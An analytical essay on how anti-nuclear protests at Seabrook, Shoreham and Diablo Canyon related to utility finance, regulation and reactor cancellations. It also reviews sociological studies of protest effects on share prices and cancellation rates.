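The Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel* credits the alliance's members with blocking more than half of the purchase, through town meetings and the boards that ran the local electric companies. The purchase did shrink by a little more than half, from 14% to 6%, but the timing fits the claim less well. A former MMWEC publicist recalls in the Clamshell Alliance's *Mass. Municipal Wholesale Electric Co* that member towns began to vote down extra nuclear capacity about two years after the 1979 deal. Bupp attributes the smaller offer to the accident, after which other possible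 buyers also lost interest. The campaigners may have strengthened some towns' opposition in 1979, but the votes the publicist remembers can only have stopped later purchases.

These votes spared the towns a large debt. MMWEC eventually borrowed about $875 million for an 11.6% stake, or roughly $75 million per percentage point. At that price, the eight points it did not buy would have cost another $600 million. Because the towns owned their utilities, residents were owners and voters as well as customers, and could refuse the debt. PSNH was left with about 35% of the plant, although the state commission would have let it reduce its share to 28%.

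### Wall Street, the Bank of Boston and one vote in the House

Some protesters targeted investors directly. On 29 October 1979, the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 crash, more than 4,000 people tried to close the New York Stock Exchange. They wanted the exchange to stop trading the shares of 61 companies in the nuclear industry. *Police Arrest 1002 Anti-Nuke Protesters At Wall St. Rally* (McKibben and Tyson, 1979) describes brokers stepping over demonstrators or crawling under police barriers to get to work. Police made 1,045 arrests by the final count. *Occupy Wall Street, 1979* (Truthout, 2011), written by two of those arrested, confirms that figure.

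The exchange had told its staff to come in two hours early and paid them overtime. It opened at ten as usual, to cheers and ticker tape from the traders. An exchange spokesman said General Electric's share price had not moved. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost was some overtime pay, and the concession cost was the business of 61 large companies. Even closing the trading floor would not have cut off PSNH's lenders. One broker told reporters that people with money would just phone in their orders.

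The organisers called the day a success anyway, because it had drawn public attention to the link between nuclear power and finance. They did get coverage, but neither McKibben and Tyson nor The Harvard Crimson's *New York Takes Stock Of Anti-Nuclear Protest* (1979) reports that any lender or company changed its plans. In the following years, the Clamshell Alliance also pressured Seabrook's investors, including the Bank of Boston. The alliance's own history mentions no loan that the bank refused or withdrew as a result.

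PSNH kept building without the charge and without a buyer for the rest of the share it wanted to sell. In 1980 it reported earnings of about $60 million, but its income included a $72 million allowance for interest on unfinished plant, which no customer had paid. Subtracting that allowance and adding back depreciation leaves about $5 million in cash, according to Bupp's table, though the text gives $23 million. That year PSNH paid its shareholders $48 million in dividends and spent $233 million on construction. Bupp concluded that the managers were liquidating the company to finish the plant.

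In 1981 PSNH asked the state for help. A bill would have authorised $500 million in bonds, which customers would repay through their electricity bills. Gallen supported it, although he had campaigned against a similar burden three years earlier, and the Senate passed it. According to the Clamshell Alliance, the House rejected it by 168 votes to 167.

The margin was one vote, so a single legislator persuaded by campaigners could have decided the outcome, but so could one who disliked debt. The alliance names nobody who switched. At the end of 1982 PSNH expected to spend another $735 million on construction over five years, and the bonds would have covered about two-thirds of that.

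### The halt, Unit 2 and the bankruptcy

In January 1982 the state commission told PSNH to cut its stake to 28% within six months or face an order to cancel Unit 2, the second reactor. Three days later the company's bonds lost their investment-grade rating. The commission then ordered work on Unit 2 to stop immediately, but the state supreme court overturned that order.

Connecticut's regulators had more success. In August 1983 they told the two Connecticut utilities in the project to stop paying for Unit 2, and PSNH halted work on it the next month. In March 1984 the engineering firm in charge put the cost of both reactors at $10.1 billion. PSNH said the total would not exceed $6.9 billion. Partners with 59% of the project voted to cancel Unit 2, and PSNH vetoed the decision, but work never resumed and the project eventually dropped the reactor. The partners and their regulators had objected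 to the price. Bupp's account gives the Clamshell Alliance and other protest groups no role in these decisions.

In April 1984 PSNH stopped work on Unit 1 as well, and 5,200 workers lost their jobs. PSNH had also put $15.9 million into Pilgrim 2, a Massachusetts reactor whose owners had cancelled it in 1981, and wanted to recover the money from its customers. That June New Hampshire's supreme court ruled that the 1979 law forbade this, because an abandoned plant is never completed. The same rule would apply if PSNH abandoned Seabrook, where it had about $1 billion at stake, so giving up on the plant had become more expensive.

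The opponents' best-known victory had therefore raised the concession cost. PSNH's shareholders would bear the whole loss if the company cancelled the reactor, but it could start charging customers for the reactor once it was finished. PSNH had argued for the opposite reading of the law, and the ruling came too late to explain why the company had persisted earlier, but it gave managers a strong reason to continue after 1984. State regulators let the company borrow again, starting with $135 million in June 1984, and in January 1986 the state supreme court voted three to two to uphold a major bond sale.

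PSNH finished building Unit 1 in October 1986 but could not run it because a dispute over evacuation plans was holding up its operating licence. While the unit stood idle, the cost of the project rose by $50 million a month. In August 1987 the company asked for an emergency 15% price rise, worth $71 million a year. It skipped a $37 million interest payment in October, and in December the bondholders' trustee demanded repayment of a $425 million bond issue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook's chief owner fights bankruptcy on many fronts*.

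The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *In re Public Service Co* (1988) held that the ban on charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP) applied even in an emergency. The judges reasoned that investors had already earned a higher return for taking the risk, and that Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH) now wanted to shift it back to customers. "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout," they wrote. The Harvard Crimson's *Seabrook Plant Files for Bankruptcy* reports that PSNH filed for bankruptcy two days later, the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression. Seabrook made up $2.1 billion of its $2.7 billion in assets.

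The Clamshell Alliance dates the bankruptcy of Public Service Company of New Hampshire to 1987 in one history and 1988 in another. The correct year is 1988. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *In re Public Service Co. of New Hampshire* (1988) shows that the judge issued the first order in the case on 29 January 1988.

### Did the opponents break the company?

The alliance says Seabrook's financial crisis began with the ban on CWIP. Readers can check this against the state commission's figures for what PSNH had invested in Unit 1.

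| Date | PSNH's investment in Unit 1 | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 1977 | $65 million | The mass occupation begins |
| April 1979 | $214 million | The ban on CWIP is a week away |
| December 1980 | $409 million | PSNH is paying dividends it cannot cover in cash |
| December 1982 | $607 million | Its bonds are below investment grade |
| December 1984 | $1,085 million | Work has stopped and restarted |
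| December 1987 | $1,766 million | Bankruptcy is a month away |

PSNH spent almost nine-tenths of the money after the ban, knowing that it could not charge customers until the plant ran. Bupp thinks that writing off Seabrook in 1980 would have been painful but hardly fatal, and puts much of the blame for what followed on the managers. On this view, the managers risked the company by continuing to build after opponents had cut off a source of money.

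If customers had paid 12% a year on the balances that the commission recorded, PSNH would have collected roughly $800 million between 1980 and 1987. That is an upper estimate, because the charge for 1987 alone would have raised bills by about 40%, which any commission would have found hard to approve. Even half that amount would have greatly helped a company that defaulted over $37 million. The ban, which organised opponents helped bring about, very probably contributed to the bankruptcy.

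The delay in licensing may have mattered even more by the end. PSNH's share of the extra $50 million a month was about $210 million a year, three times what the emergency price rise would have raised. Much of this was interest on money already spent, as in the five-year example.

It is much harder to credit protesters with the wider decline of nuclear power. In New Jersey, which had no law against CWIP, a utility abandoned the Forked River reactor after spending $397 million. The New Hampshire judges pointed out that utilities in other states without such a law had dropped unfinished reactors because of the market, while PSNH had carried on under the ban. In Washington State, a public power agency defaulted on $2.5 billion in bonds and scrapped two of its five planned reactors. The League of Conservation Voters' *1983 Scorecard Vote* (1983), which was not sympathetic to the industry, attributed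 the cancellations to a surplus of power. Amory Lovins, a prominent critic of nuclear energy, also said that its fundamental problem was economics rather than politics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Public utilities desperate to recoup money invested in nuclear power*.

These pressures affected Seabrook too. Demand for electricity slumped across the country, and interest rates reached record levels just as the company was borrowing most. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania added more to Seabrook's budget in a year than the occupations had in four. After it, federal regulators all but stopped licensing new plants for two years and demanded design changes, which PSNH blamed for much of the increase in its estimate to $3.2 billion in March 1980.

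But opponents did help bring about some of the new rules. In 1972 and 1973, outside critics made the federal Atomic Energy Commission hold 125 days of hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a catastrophic accident. The commission tightened its rules, and Bupp calls the result the first of many expensive redesigns. The hearings ended some years before the Clamshell Alliance was founded. As in the fight over the cooling tunnels, people with technical arguments persuaded officials who had the power to say no.

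### Who paid in the end

Unit 1 started up in June 1990 and began commercial operation that August. The alliance gives the final cost as $6.2 billion in one place and $6.5 billion in another. RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* gives $6.6 billion. The magazine is a trade publication for electric co-operatives, two of which also went bankrupt over the plant. Its figure fits the earlier records best. Los Angeles Times' *Reorganization Plan Due for N.H. Utility* put the cost at $5.7 billion in December 1988, and another 18 months at $50 million a month brings it to $6.6 billion.

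Northeast Utilities, a larger company, bought PSNH and its share of the reactor under a 1990 agreement on future electricity prices. The state commission and the bankruptcy court had approved the agreement. The ban protected customers only until the plant was running. Years later the Clamshell Alliance was still complaining about a "transition charge" on electricity bills, which it described as nuclear debt under another name.

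## Shoreham and Diablo Canyon: the same tactic with opposite results

In June 1979, about two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, police on Long Island arrested more than 500 people who had climbed the fence of a nuclear plant at Shoreham, 60 miles east of Manhattan. In September 1981, police arrested more than three times as many at Diablo Canyon, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Both groups had copied the Clamshell Alliance's training and affinity groups. Shoreham never sold any electricity, while Diablo Canyon still sells it, so the size of the crowd cannot explain the different results.

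### A wet Sunday on Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility, had proposed the Shoreham plant in 1965 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million. By 1979 the cost had risen to $1.5 billion and the plant was about 80% complete. The main group protesting at the site was the Shad Alliance, short for Sound-Hudson Against Atomic Development. An earlier attempt to occupy the site, in 1978, had ended in 40 arrests.

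On 3 June 1979, groups of 10 to 20 people, all with eight hours of training, put ladders against the fence at Shoreham and laid blankets over the barbed wire. The Harvard Crimson reported that policemen steadied the ladders, helped people down and then arrested them. Newsday puts the arrests at 571. About 15,000 others attended a legal rally on the beach nearby, the largest political demonstration Suffolk County had seen.

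The occupation stopped construction for one day, a Sunday, when little work went on. Security cost LILCO an estimated $250,000, about one six-thousandth of the price of the plant, and the company could expect to recover that from its customers. One of the people arrested told The Harvard Crimson, "This plant is going to be finished, let's face it," and LILCO finished it by 1984.

### How a county held up a federal licence

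Suffolk County had no authority over reactor safety, which belonged to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But it had police, roads and emergency services, and these became important to licensing after the Three Mile Island accident, during which utilities and local governments had coordinated badly. In 1980 Congress told the NRC not to license a plant without an acceptable emergency plan for the surrounding area. The NRC then wrote a rule that it would issue no operating licence without "reasonable assurance" that people could and would be protected.

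The rule set out sixteen standards for these plans, mainly for a zone of about ten miles around the plant. The NRC expected state and local governments to write the plans, because those governments would have to carry them out. Congress had allowed for a utility to write a plan alone, but the NRC wrote many of the standards assuming that officials would cooperate.

On 17 February 1983 the Suffolk legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the county after a serious accident. Anyone leaving Long Island by road has to go west through New York City, and residents east of the plant would first have to drive towards it. The new governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored. The company had to write a plan that relied on its own resources.

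A group that supported the plant sued the county, and LILCO joined in. The courts sided with Suffolk. The Second Circuit held in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987) that the county had not stopped LILCO from applying for a licence and had merely refused to cooperate. Only the NRC could reject the application, and its licensing board had done so in August 1985 because LILCO's plan was inadequate without the county's help.

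The commissioners overruled their board in July 1986. They reasoned that in a real accident, county and state officials would do their best to protect people, and would use LILCO's plan because it was better than none. Lawyers called this the "realism doctrine". It allowed the NRC to largely disregard the county's refusal, which had been a reason to deny the licence, though years of further hearings followed.

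### Did the march produce the refusal?

People who took part in the 1979 protest think it helped stop the Shoreham plant. CounterPunch's *The Battle to Stop the Shoreham Nuclear Plant, Revisited* (2019) calls it important in stopping the plant, and in it a founder of the Shad Alliance recalls that activists voted out county officials who favoured nuclear power. In The Suffolk Times' *A look back at the Shoreham nuclear plant protest, 40 years later* (2019), Nora Bredes, who led a coalition of Shoreham's opponents in the 1980s, also linked the protest to the political campaign that followed.

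This is plausible, because county legislators depend on local votes and thousands of those voters had protested on the beach in the rain. But it is hard to separate the march's effect from other causes. In 1981, two years after the march, 43% of Long Islanders opposed the plant. By 1986, 74% did. In between, they had seen the plant's price multiply, waited up to two weeks for LILCO to restore power after Hurricane Gloria, and read about Chernobyl. The county had also voted well before the hurricane and Chernobyl. Most likely, the march helped build an organised opposition, which then used a planning rule that did not exist at the time of the march.

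### Closing a plant that had its licence

Shoreham did get an operating licence, contrary to the usual story that it closed because it could not get one. On 20 April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let it run at full power, as the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. It was the first American plant to get a licence based on a utility's own emergency plan. But by then LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to New York State for $1.

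The company had little room to refuse. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO* (1996) calculates that at the end of 1988 it had $4 billion tied up in Shoreham and needed $575 million for the coming year, while its operations brought in $235 million in cash. It faced bankruptcy without a large price rise, and the state's Public Service Commission set its prices. In December 1985, the commission had ruled that $1.4 billion of the plant's cost came from bad management and that shareholders must bear that amount.

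New York had also threatened to take the company over. In 1986 the legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy LILCO, by compulsion if necessary, and close Shoreham. In the spring of 1988 the authority made three offers, starting at $8.75 a share and ending at $12, and LILCO's board rejected them all.

Cuomo then negotiated a first agreement, in May 1988, under which LILCO would give up the plant and get price rises of 5% a year for three years. "We have gotten everything we wanted," Cuomo said in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The legislature refused to ratify the agreement because it had set up the authority to replace LILCO, not to rescue it. In December a federal jury added to the pressure by finding that LILCO had lied to the state to obtain price rises for Shoreham, a verdict that could have cost the company $1.8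 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). LILCO settled that case in February 1989 for $400 million in lower bills.

Cuomo and LILCO signed a revised agreement the same month that no longer depended on the legislature. LILCO's shareholders approved it in June, and the state's highest court later upheld it in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*. Hancock dissented, calling the agreement a publicly financed rescue that contradicted the 1986 law. Hancock's list of what LILCO received included the price rises, a $2 billion tax loss, access to state bonds and a promise of prices high enough to resume dividends.

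The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) worked out who paid for what.

| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost that the state blamed on bad management | $1.4 billion | LILCO's shareholders |
| The rest of the construction cost | $4.2 billion | Customers, over 40 years |
| Closing and dismantling the plant, with taxes and upkeep | $965 million | Customers |

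The first two rows add up to the $5.6 billion that LILCO said it had spent, including $2 billion in borrowing costs. While customers repaid LILCO's investment, they also had to pay the company a return on it. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* estimated that the company would collect $14 billion for Shoreham over the 40 years. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for the plant, about a third of its electricity bill. LILCO's officials pointed out that shareholders had also gone without dividends for five years, which the officials valued at about $1 billion.

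Part of the bill was avoidable. In 1985 LILCO ran low-power tests, which made the reactor radioactive, because its managers expected to get the full licence. Dismantling the plant afterwards cost $181.5 million.

In Luders's terms, New York lowered the concession cost. The plant was worth billions to LILCO only if someone paid for it, and the state arranged for customers, including the opponents' neighbours, to pay whether it ran or not. The opponents got all they had asked for at Shoreham. Richard Kessel, who later headed the power authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made the deal. Kessel had an interest in crediting the state, but the NRC's vote supports his claim.

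### Diablo Canyon and the mirror image

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, began building at Diablo Canyon in 1968. In 1972 a reporter learned that oil company geologists had found a fault about two and a half miles offshore, and regulators made PG&E redesign and strengthen the plant. The Abalone Alliance, founded in 1977, held its first blockade that August. Police arrested 47 people, and 487 the following year.

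The blockade of September 1981 was much bigger. It lasted about two weeks and led to 1,901 arrests, according to The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981). That was more than in the mass arrest at Seabrook. The NRC's commissioners still authorised a licence on 21 September to load fuel and test the first reactor at up to 5% of its power, and their staff issued it the next day.

Also on 21 September, an engineer in the PG&E group that designed pipe supports noticed something odd about a set of drawings. Dircks's *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*, the NRC's report on the error, gives a day-by-day account. The engineer spent two days checking, then told a supervisor. By 25 September PG&E's managers had heard of the engineer's concern. They called their earthquake consultants and learned that the consultants had used the wrong drawings. On 27 September the plant's superintendent told the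 NRC's resident inspector.

Diablo Canyon's two reactor buildings are mirror images. In March 1977 PG&E sent the consultants drawings of the second building so they could calculate how strongly an earthquake would shake the equipment at each point. They knew the drawings showed the second building but didn't know the first was reversed, and they treated the two as identical. PG&E thought the results were for the first building, so it designed that building's pipe supports to withstand shaking calculated for the wrong places and had to modify 31 of them.

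Further checks found more errors. The consultants had used the wrong weights for some equipment, and PG&E had never designed or installed two of the shock absorbers its pipes needed. In January 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, explained to Congressman Leon Panetta that the NRC had missed the errors because its staff had reviewed PG&E's methods but had not checked the data the company put into them. Palladino was sure that the NRC would have held back the licence if it had known in time.

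The NRC suspended the licence on 19 November 1981. PG&E could not load fuel until an independent firm had checked the earthquake design, and the NRC had to approve the firm and its plan. The review began badly because PG&E had commented on drafts of its consultant's report before the NRC received it, and statements by the company's representatives led the NRC to believe that PG&E had not seen any drafts. The NRC opened an investigation.

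The blockade had no part in the discovery, though both happened in the same fortnight. The engineer was checking pipes in the second reactor because of NRC Bulletin 79-14, a 1979 instruction to make sure that piping matched its earthquake analysis. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that fought the plant through litigation, has a better claim to credit. It says it caused delays that kept the reactor from starting before anyone found the mistake. That claim supports the use of hearings rather than blockades, and it may well be right, since the drawings had been wrong for four and a half years.

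The protest could still have affected how the NRC reacted. Panetta wrote to Palladino on 1 October, days after the error became known, and Palladino admitted that the error had damaged the public's view of licensing. The NRC had just approved the plant during a blockade in which 1,901 people were arrested, so it had good reason to look strict. But the errors were serious enough to explain the suspension on their own, and the NRC's reports don't mention the blockade.

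PG&E could also fix the particular pipe supports and calculations the NRC had objected to, and the NRC dropped its objection once the company had done so. Shoreham's owner could not change the shape of Long Island, which was why Suffolk County said the area could not be evacuated safely. The governor of California and Diablo Canyon's legal opponents had 15 days to comment on who should do the checking, but the NRC kept the decision. In 1984 affinity groups blockaded the gates again, over four months. The first reactor began commercial operation in May 1985 and the second in March 1986.

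### Massachusetts tries Suffolk's method

Several Massachusetts towns lay within Seabrook's ten-mile emergency zone. Like Suffolk, the towns and the state declined to take part in emergency planning. Opponents had a strong practical argument because large crowds filled the beaches near the plant on summer weekends. The dispute held up the licence for the finished reactor while PSNH, Seabrook's lead owner, slid into bankruptcy.

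Late in 1987 the NRC wrote the realism doctrine into its rules. When a government refused to plan, the NRC would assume that officials would do their best in an emergency, and could presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan. A state could rebut that presumption, for example by producing a workable plan of its own, which Massachusetts had refused to do.

Massachusetts, New York and Suffolk County challenged the rule together. They argued mainly that the NRC had no basis for presuming that a government would follow a plan it had rejected. The First Circuit disagreed in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The judges thought it common sense that officials facing a real accident would use the only plan they had, whatever they had thought of it before. They added that Congress had three times allowed licences based on a utility's plan, so the NRC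 was entitled to make such plans usable.

PSNH and its partners wrote the plan for the Massachusetts side, and New Hampshire wrote its own. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Buckley (1991) recounts that Massachusetts then offered experts to estimate the radiation doses that people on the beaches might receive. The NRC refused to hear them because it judged plans by its sixteen standards, not by the effects of imagined accidents. On 7 November 1989 an appeal board sent four parts of New Hampshire's plan back for more work, including the arrangements for sheltering beachgoers. Two days later the licensing board authorised the licence anyway, and afterwards explained that the remaining faults were not significant enough to prevent it. The NRC agreed and issued the licence on 15 March 1990, and Buckley's court upheld it.

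Shoreham and Seabrook both got full-power licences over the objections of a local or neighbouring government, Shoreham about eleven months earlier. A government's refusal to take part in emergency planning could delay a reactor for years, at great expense to its owner, but after 1987 it could no longer block a licence on its own.

Shoreham closed because its opponents had also won over a government with power over the plant's owner. New York set LILCO's prices, could threaten to buy the company, and could offer it a way to recover its money without running the plant. Massachusetts had no such power over PSNH, whose prices New Hampshire set. New Hampshire had written an evacuation plan to help Seabrook open, and its law against charging for unfinished plants meant that PSNH's investors could recover their money from customers only if Seabrook ran. At Diablo Canyon, only the NRC could refuse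 PG&E, and it wanted the pipe supports fixed.

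## What studies of many protests and many companies found

Seabrook, Shoreham and Diablo Canyon differed in their owners, state governments and geography, so comparing them cannot show how much the protests contributed to the outcomes. Since the 2000s, some sociologists and management scholars have compared hundreds of cases to see whether companies that faced protests did worse, or gave up more reactors, than companies that did not.

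Most of these studies draw on one project, the Dynamics of Collective Action. Its researchers went through every issue of the New York Times from 1960 to 1995 and recorded each public protest they found, with its place, size, demands and tactics. The archive holds about 23,000 protests. In *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, Piazza and Perretti (2019) count 341 protests against nuclear power.

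### How to measure investors' reactions

In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of how protests affected companies' share prices. It covered 342 protests between 1962 and 1990 against companies listed on the stock market. Labour was the most common issue, with 67 protests, followed by nuclear threats and safety with 38.

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to protest, so King and Soule used an event study, which estimates how a share would have performed without the event. They measured how closely the company's share had followed the market over the 239 days before each protest period, and used this to calculate an expected return for each day around the protest. They then subtracted the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

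Suppose that an invented company's share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market, up or down.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Protest | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.5% | −0.7% |
| After the protest | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.5% | +0.1% |

The share price rose on the day of the protest, but by less than expected from the market's movement. The abnormal returns over the three days add up to −0.8%. If the company was worth $10 billion, its shareholders ended up about $80 million worse off than if the shares had moved as expected.

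King and Soule added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before each protest to five days after it. They started the count early because organisers often announce a protest in advance. The average total was −1.03%. They then removed every case in which the company had other important news in the same period, such as an earnings report, a lawsuit or layoffs. The drop in the remaining 274 cases was 0.40%. Brigham Young University, where King then taught, used these two figures to give a range of 0.4% to 1.0%.

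The lower figure is safer to use, because more than half of the original drop disappeared once cases with other news were removed. However, it narrowly misses statistical significance. The test statistic for the 274 cases is 1.90, and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96. Over a shorter period of 11 days, the drop is significant, at 2.02. There is probably a small effect, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

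Results also varied widely around this average. The standard deviation of the total abnormal return was almost nine percentage points, so a typical company's shares could easily gain or lose several per cent in those weeks regardless of the protest. BYU illustrates the finding with a blockade of freight trains in Ontario by Mohawk protesters in April 2006. By the end of the next trading day, the railway's shares had fallen 5.8% below their expected return. That is more than five times the average, and one case cannot show how much of the fall the blockade caused. The same calculation cannot be done for the blockade at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading, because the shares had no earlier returns to compare with.

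### Newspaper coverage and crowd size

King and Soule next asked which protests came with the largest falls in share price, using the 255 for which they had full data. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the New York Times was associated with a further drop of a tenth of a percentage point. The median article had eight paragraphs. The longest had 202, which would imply a loss of a fifth of the company's value, so the pattern cannot hold for very long articles. Share prices fell about four percentage points more with protests about labour than with protests about other issues, and between five and six points more with protests on behalf of consumers. Investors seem to have worried most when the complaint came from, or concerned, people the company depended on, such as workers and customers.

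Companies that the newspaper had often written about in the previous year lost less. King and Soule argue that investors already knew about these companies' faults, so a protest gave them little new information. King told BYU that a small protester's best weapon was "the media giving the story a lot of space".

The number of protesters, the number of groups sponsoring the protest and the presence of a boycott had no detectable effect. King interprets the boycott result as a sign that investors respond more to information than to an immediate loss of sales. That may be true, but only about 18 of the 255 protests (7%) involved a boycott, which is too few to rule out a considerable effect.

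King and Soule estimated that 1,000 more participants would lower the share price by another 1.5 points, but the margin of error included zero. This is weak evidence that crowd size doesn't matter. The average protest in the sample had about 90 participants, so we can infer very little from this result about a crowd of 20,000.

Using a newspaper to find the protests creates a further problem. A march of 10,000 people gets into the paper because of its size, but a protest by 20 people gets in only if something else about it is striking, such as protesters chaining themselves to a door. The small protests that reach the paper are therefore unusually newsworthy, and comparing them with large ones will make size look less important than it is.

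King and Soule did not measure whether any of the companies changed its conduct. They describe one case in which shareholders acted after the share price fell. In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian employees, and activists responded with protests and a national boycott. There was no evidence that sales had dropped, but the shares fell 26% below their expected return that January, and shareholders eventually proposed a resolution to make the company ban such discrimination. King and Soule's other example is Shoreham, where they think protests weakened investors' confidence and drove up costs until the utility gave up. Their account leaves out the state government, which set the utility's prices and bought the plant.

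### Which reactors did the utilities give up?

A cancelled reactor is better evidence of a company's conduct than a share price. Utilities in the United States never finished about half of the reactors that federal regulators approved. Slow growth in demand, high interest rates and the accident at Three Mile Island explain the industry's overall decline, but they affected every unfinished reactor. According to Alessandro Piazza's *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), utilities cancelled 39 reactors and completed 67 in the 1980s. Piazza wanted to know why some utilities gave up while others carried on.

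Piazza's dissertation contains two studies, written with different colleagues, that reach different conclusions about protest. Piazza and Fabrizio Perretti published one of them in 2015 as *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*. They studied 214 reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. They left out reactors that a state government or a court had stopped, because they were interested in companies' own decisions.

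Piazza and Perretti measured public disapproval by the share of New York Times articles about nuclear power that were negative over the previous three years. Piazza read and classified about 5,700 articles. When disapproval rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a utility would cancel a reactor rose by about 13% on average. The increase was up to 20% when the newspaper published little about nuclear power and about 5% when it published a lot. Piazza and Perretti think people get used to a subject they read about constantly, so a company that survives the first wave of criticism faces less pressure later.

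This fits King and Soule's results better than it first appears to, because in both studies news had the most effect while it was still new. King and Soule found that a long article about a new protest hurt a company's share price, but that extensive past coverage of the company protected it.

Piazza and Perretti found that utilities were less likely to cancel nuclear projects when a larger share of their generating units were already nuclear. They argue that companies that rely heavily on nuclear power see it as part of their identity. They doubt that money already spent explains the pattern, because the amount did not differ much between projects. That doubt is hard to accept after Seabrook, where the amount already spent strongly influenced the owner's decision to continue.

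Piazza and Perretti counted the anti-nuclear protests in each reactor's state over the previous two years and included the number as a control. More protests were not associated with more cancellations in any of the ten versions of their analysis. In their full model, more protests were associated with slightly fewer cancellations.

Piazza and Perretti's result for disapproval has two serious weaknesses. First, their measure has only one value a year for the whole country, so it will pick up anything else that was going badly for nuclear power that year. They allowed for the accident at Three Mile Island and the prices of coal and oil, but not for interest rates or electricity demand. Second, some of the articles they classed as negative were about economics. One of their examples reports that reactor construction was ending because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. A utility that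 cancelled a reactor after reading that article may have been responding to the costs rather than to disapproval.

They did try to check whether the cancelled reactors were simply the expensive ones. They found no significant difference in cost, but they had estimates for only 84 reactors, of which 10 had been cancelled. The estimates also came from a formula based on features such as size, location and the builder's experience, which would leave out the cost of a dispute over cooling tunnels or evacuation plans.

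### Protests near the reactors

Piazza's other paper, written with the sociologist Dan Wang, starts with a comparison that seems to favour the protesters. For each of 241 reactors, Piazza and Wang checked whether the New York Times had reported an anti-nuclear protest within 100 miles before the reactor was completed or cancelled.

| | Cancelled | Completed | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest within 100 miles | 82 | 30 | 73% |
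| No protest within 100 miles | 30 | 99 | 23% |

A nearby nuclear accident made no such difference. Utilities cancelled 45% of the reactors that had one and 47% of those that did not.

Piazza and Wang say that the comparison does not prove that protest caused the cancellations. Because of timing, protested reactors would have been cancelled more often even if the protests had achieved nothing. Anti-nuclear protests became common only after 1975 and peaked in 1979. Utilities cancelled almost no reactors in the early 1970s but more than ten a year in the early 1980s. A reactor still on paper in 1980 was therefore much more likely to face both protest and cancellation than one finished in 1972. Slow projects also gave protesters more years to turn up.

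Piazza and Wang therefore compared the protests with one another. They paired each protest with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles, which gave them 1,169 pairs, and followed each pair until the utility cancelled the reactor or connected it to the grid. They used competing-risks regression to estimate how the features of a protest affected the rate of cancellation. This method accounts for the fact that a utility can no longer cancel a reactor it has completed.

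Cancellation was more likely after protests that used several tactics, such as a march combined with a petition, and less likely after protests that added other demands, such as nuclear disarmament. Using several tactics helped most when protesters kept to the single demand. Nearby protests about unrelated issues also made cancellation less likely. Piazza and Wang explain all of these findings by the public's limited attention, which is divided when protesters make several demands.

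Crowd size again had no detectable effect, nor did the number of anti-nuclear protests in the area over the previous two years. If protest worked mainly by wearing a company down, the number of protests should have mattered.

The cancellation rate was roughly a quarter higher when a protest was 50 miles further from the reactor, and protests in big cities were also linked to more cancellations than protests elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that protests succeed by winning over the reactor's neighbours. City protests may reach officials, lenders and journalists, who matter more to a utility than the neighbours do. Reactors near big cities may also have been in more trouble for other reasons, such as the difficulty of planning an evacuation.

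All these results look more precise than they are because the same reactors are counted repeatedly. Only 112 reactors had a protest nearby, so each appears in about ten pairs on average, and a single decision by one utility can count as ten successes. The findings about tactics and demands are therefore tentative, though plausible. The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups in 1975 and also found that those with a single issue did better.

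### Did disruption help or hurt?

When members of the Clamshell Alliance argued about cutting the fence at Seabrook, they were debating what sociologists now call the radical flank effect. A movement's most confrontational members can help its moderates by making them look reasonable and giving officials a reason to deal with them, or hurt the moderates by making the whole cause look dangerous. The effect on officials matters a great deal in a regulated industry, because a regulatory commission can give moderates much of what they want without the company's agreement.

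Piazza and Wang found that among protests with the same number of tactics, each additional disruptive tactic, such as trespassing, was associated with a 7% to 10% lower cancellation rate. When they did not adjust for the number of tactics, disruption had no clear effect. Violence made no detectable difference, but this means little because only about 1% of the pairs in the sample involved it.

This compares protests by the tactics their own participants used, so it doesn't quite test the radical flank effect, which is about how one group's tactics affect another group. A blockade might fail to stop a reactor but still make a regulator more willing to listen to another group's lawyers at the next hearing. Earlier research gives no clear answer either. Gamson linked disruptive and even violent tactics to success, but later researchers found that they brought no advantage or did harm.

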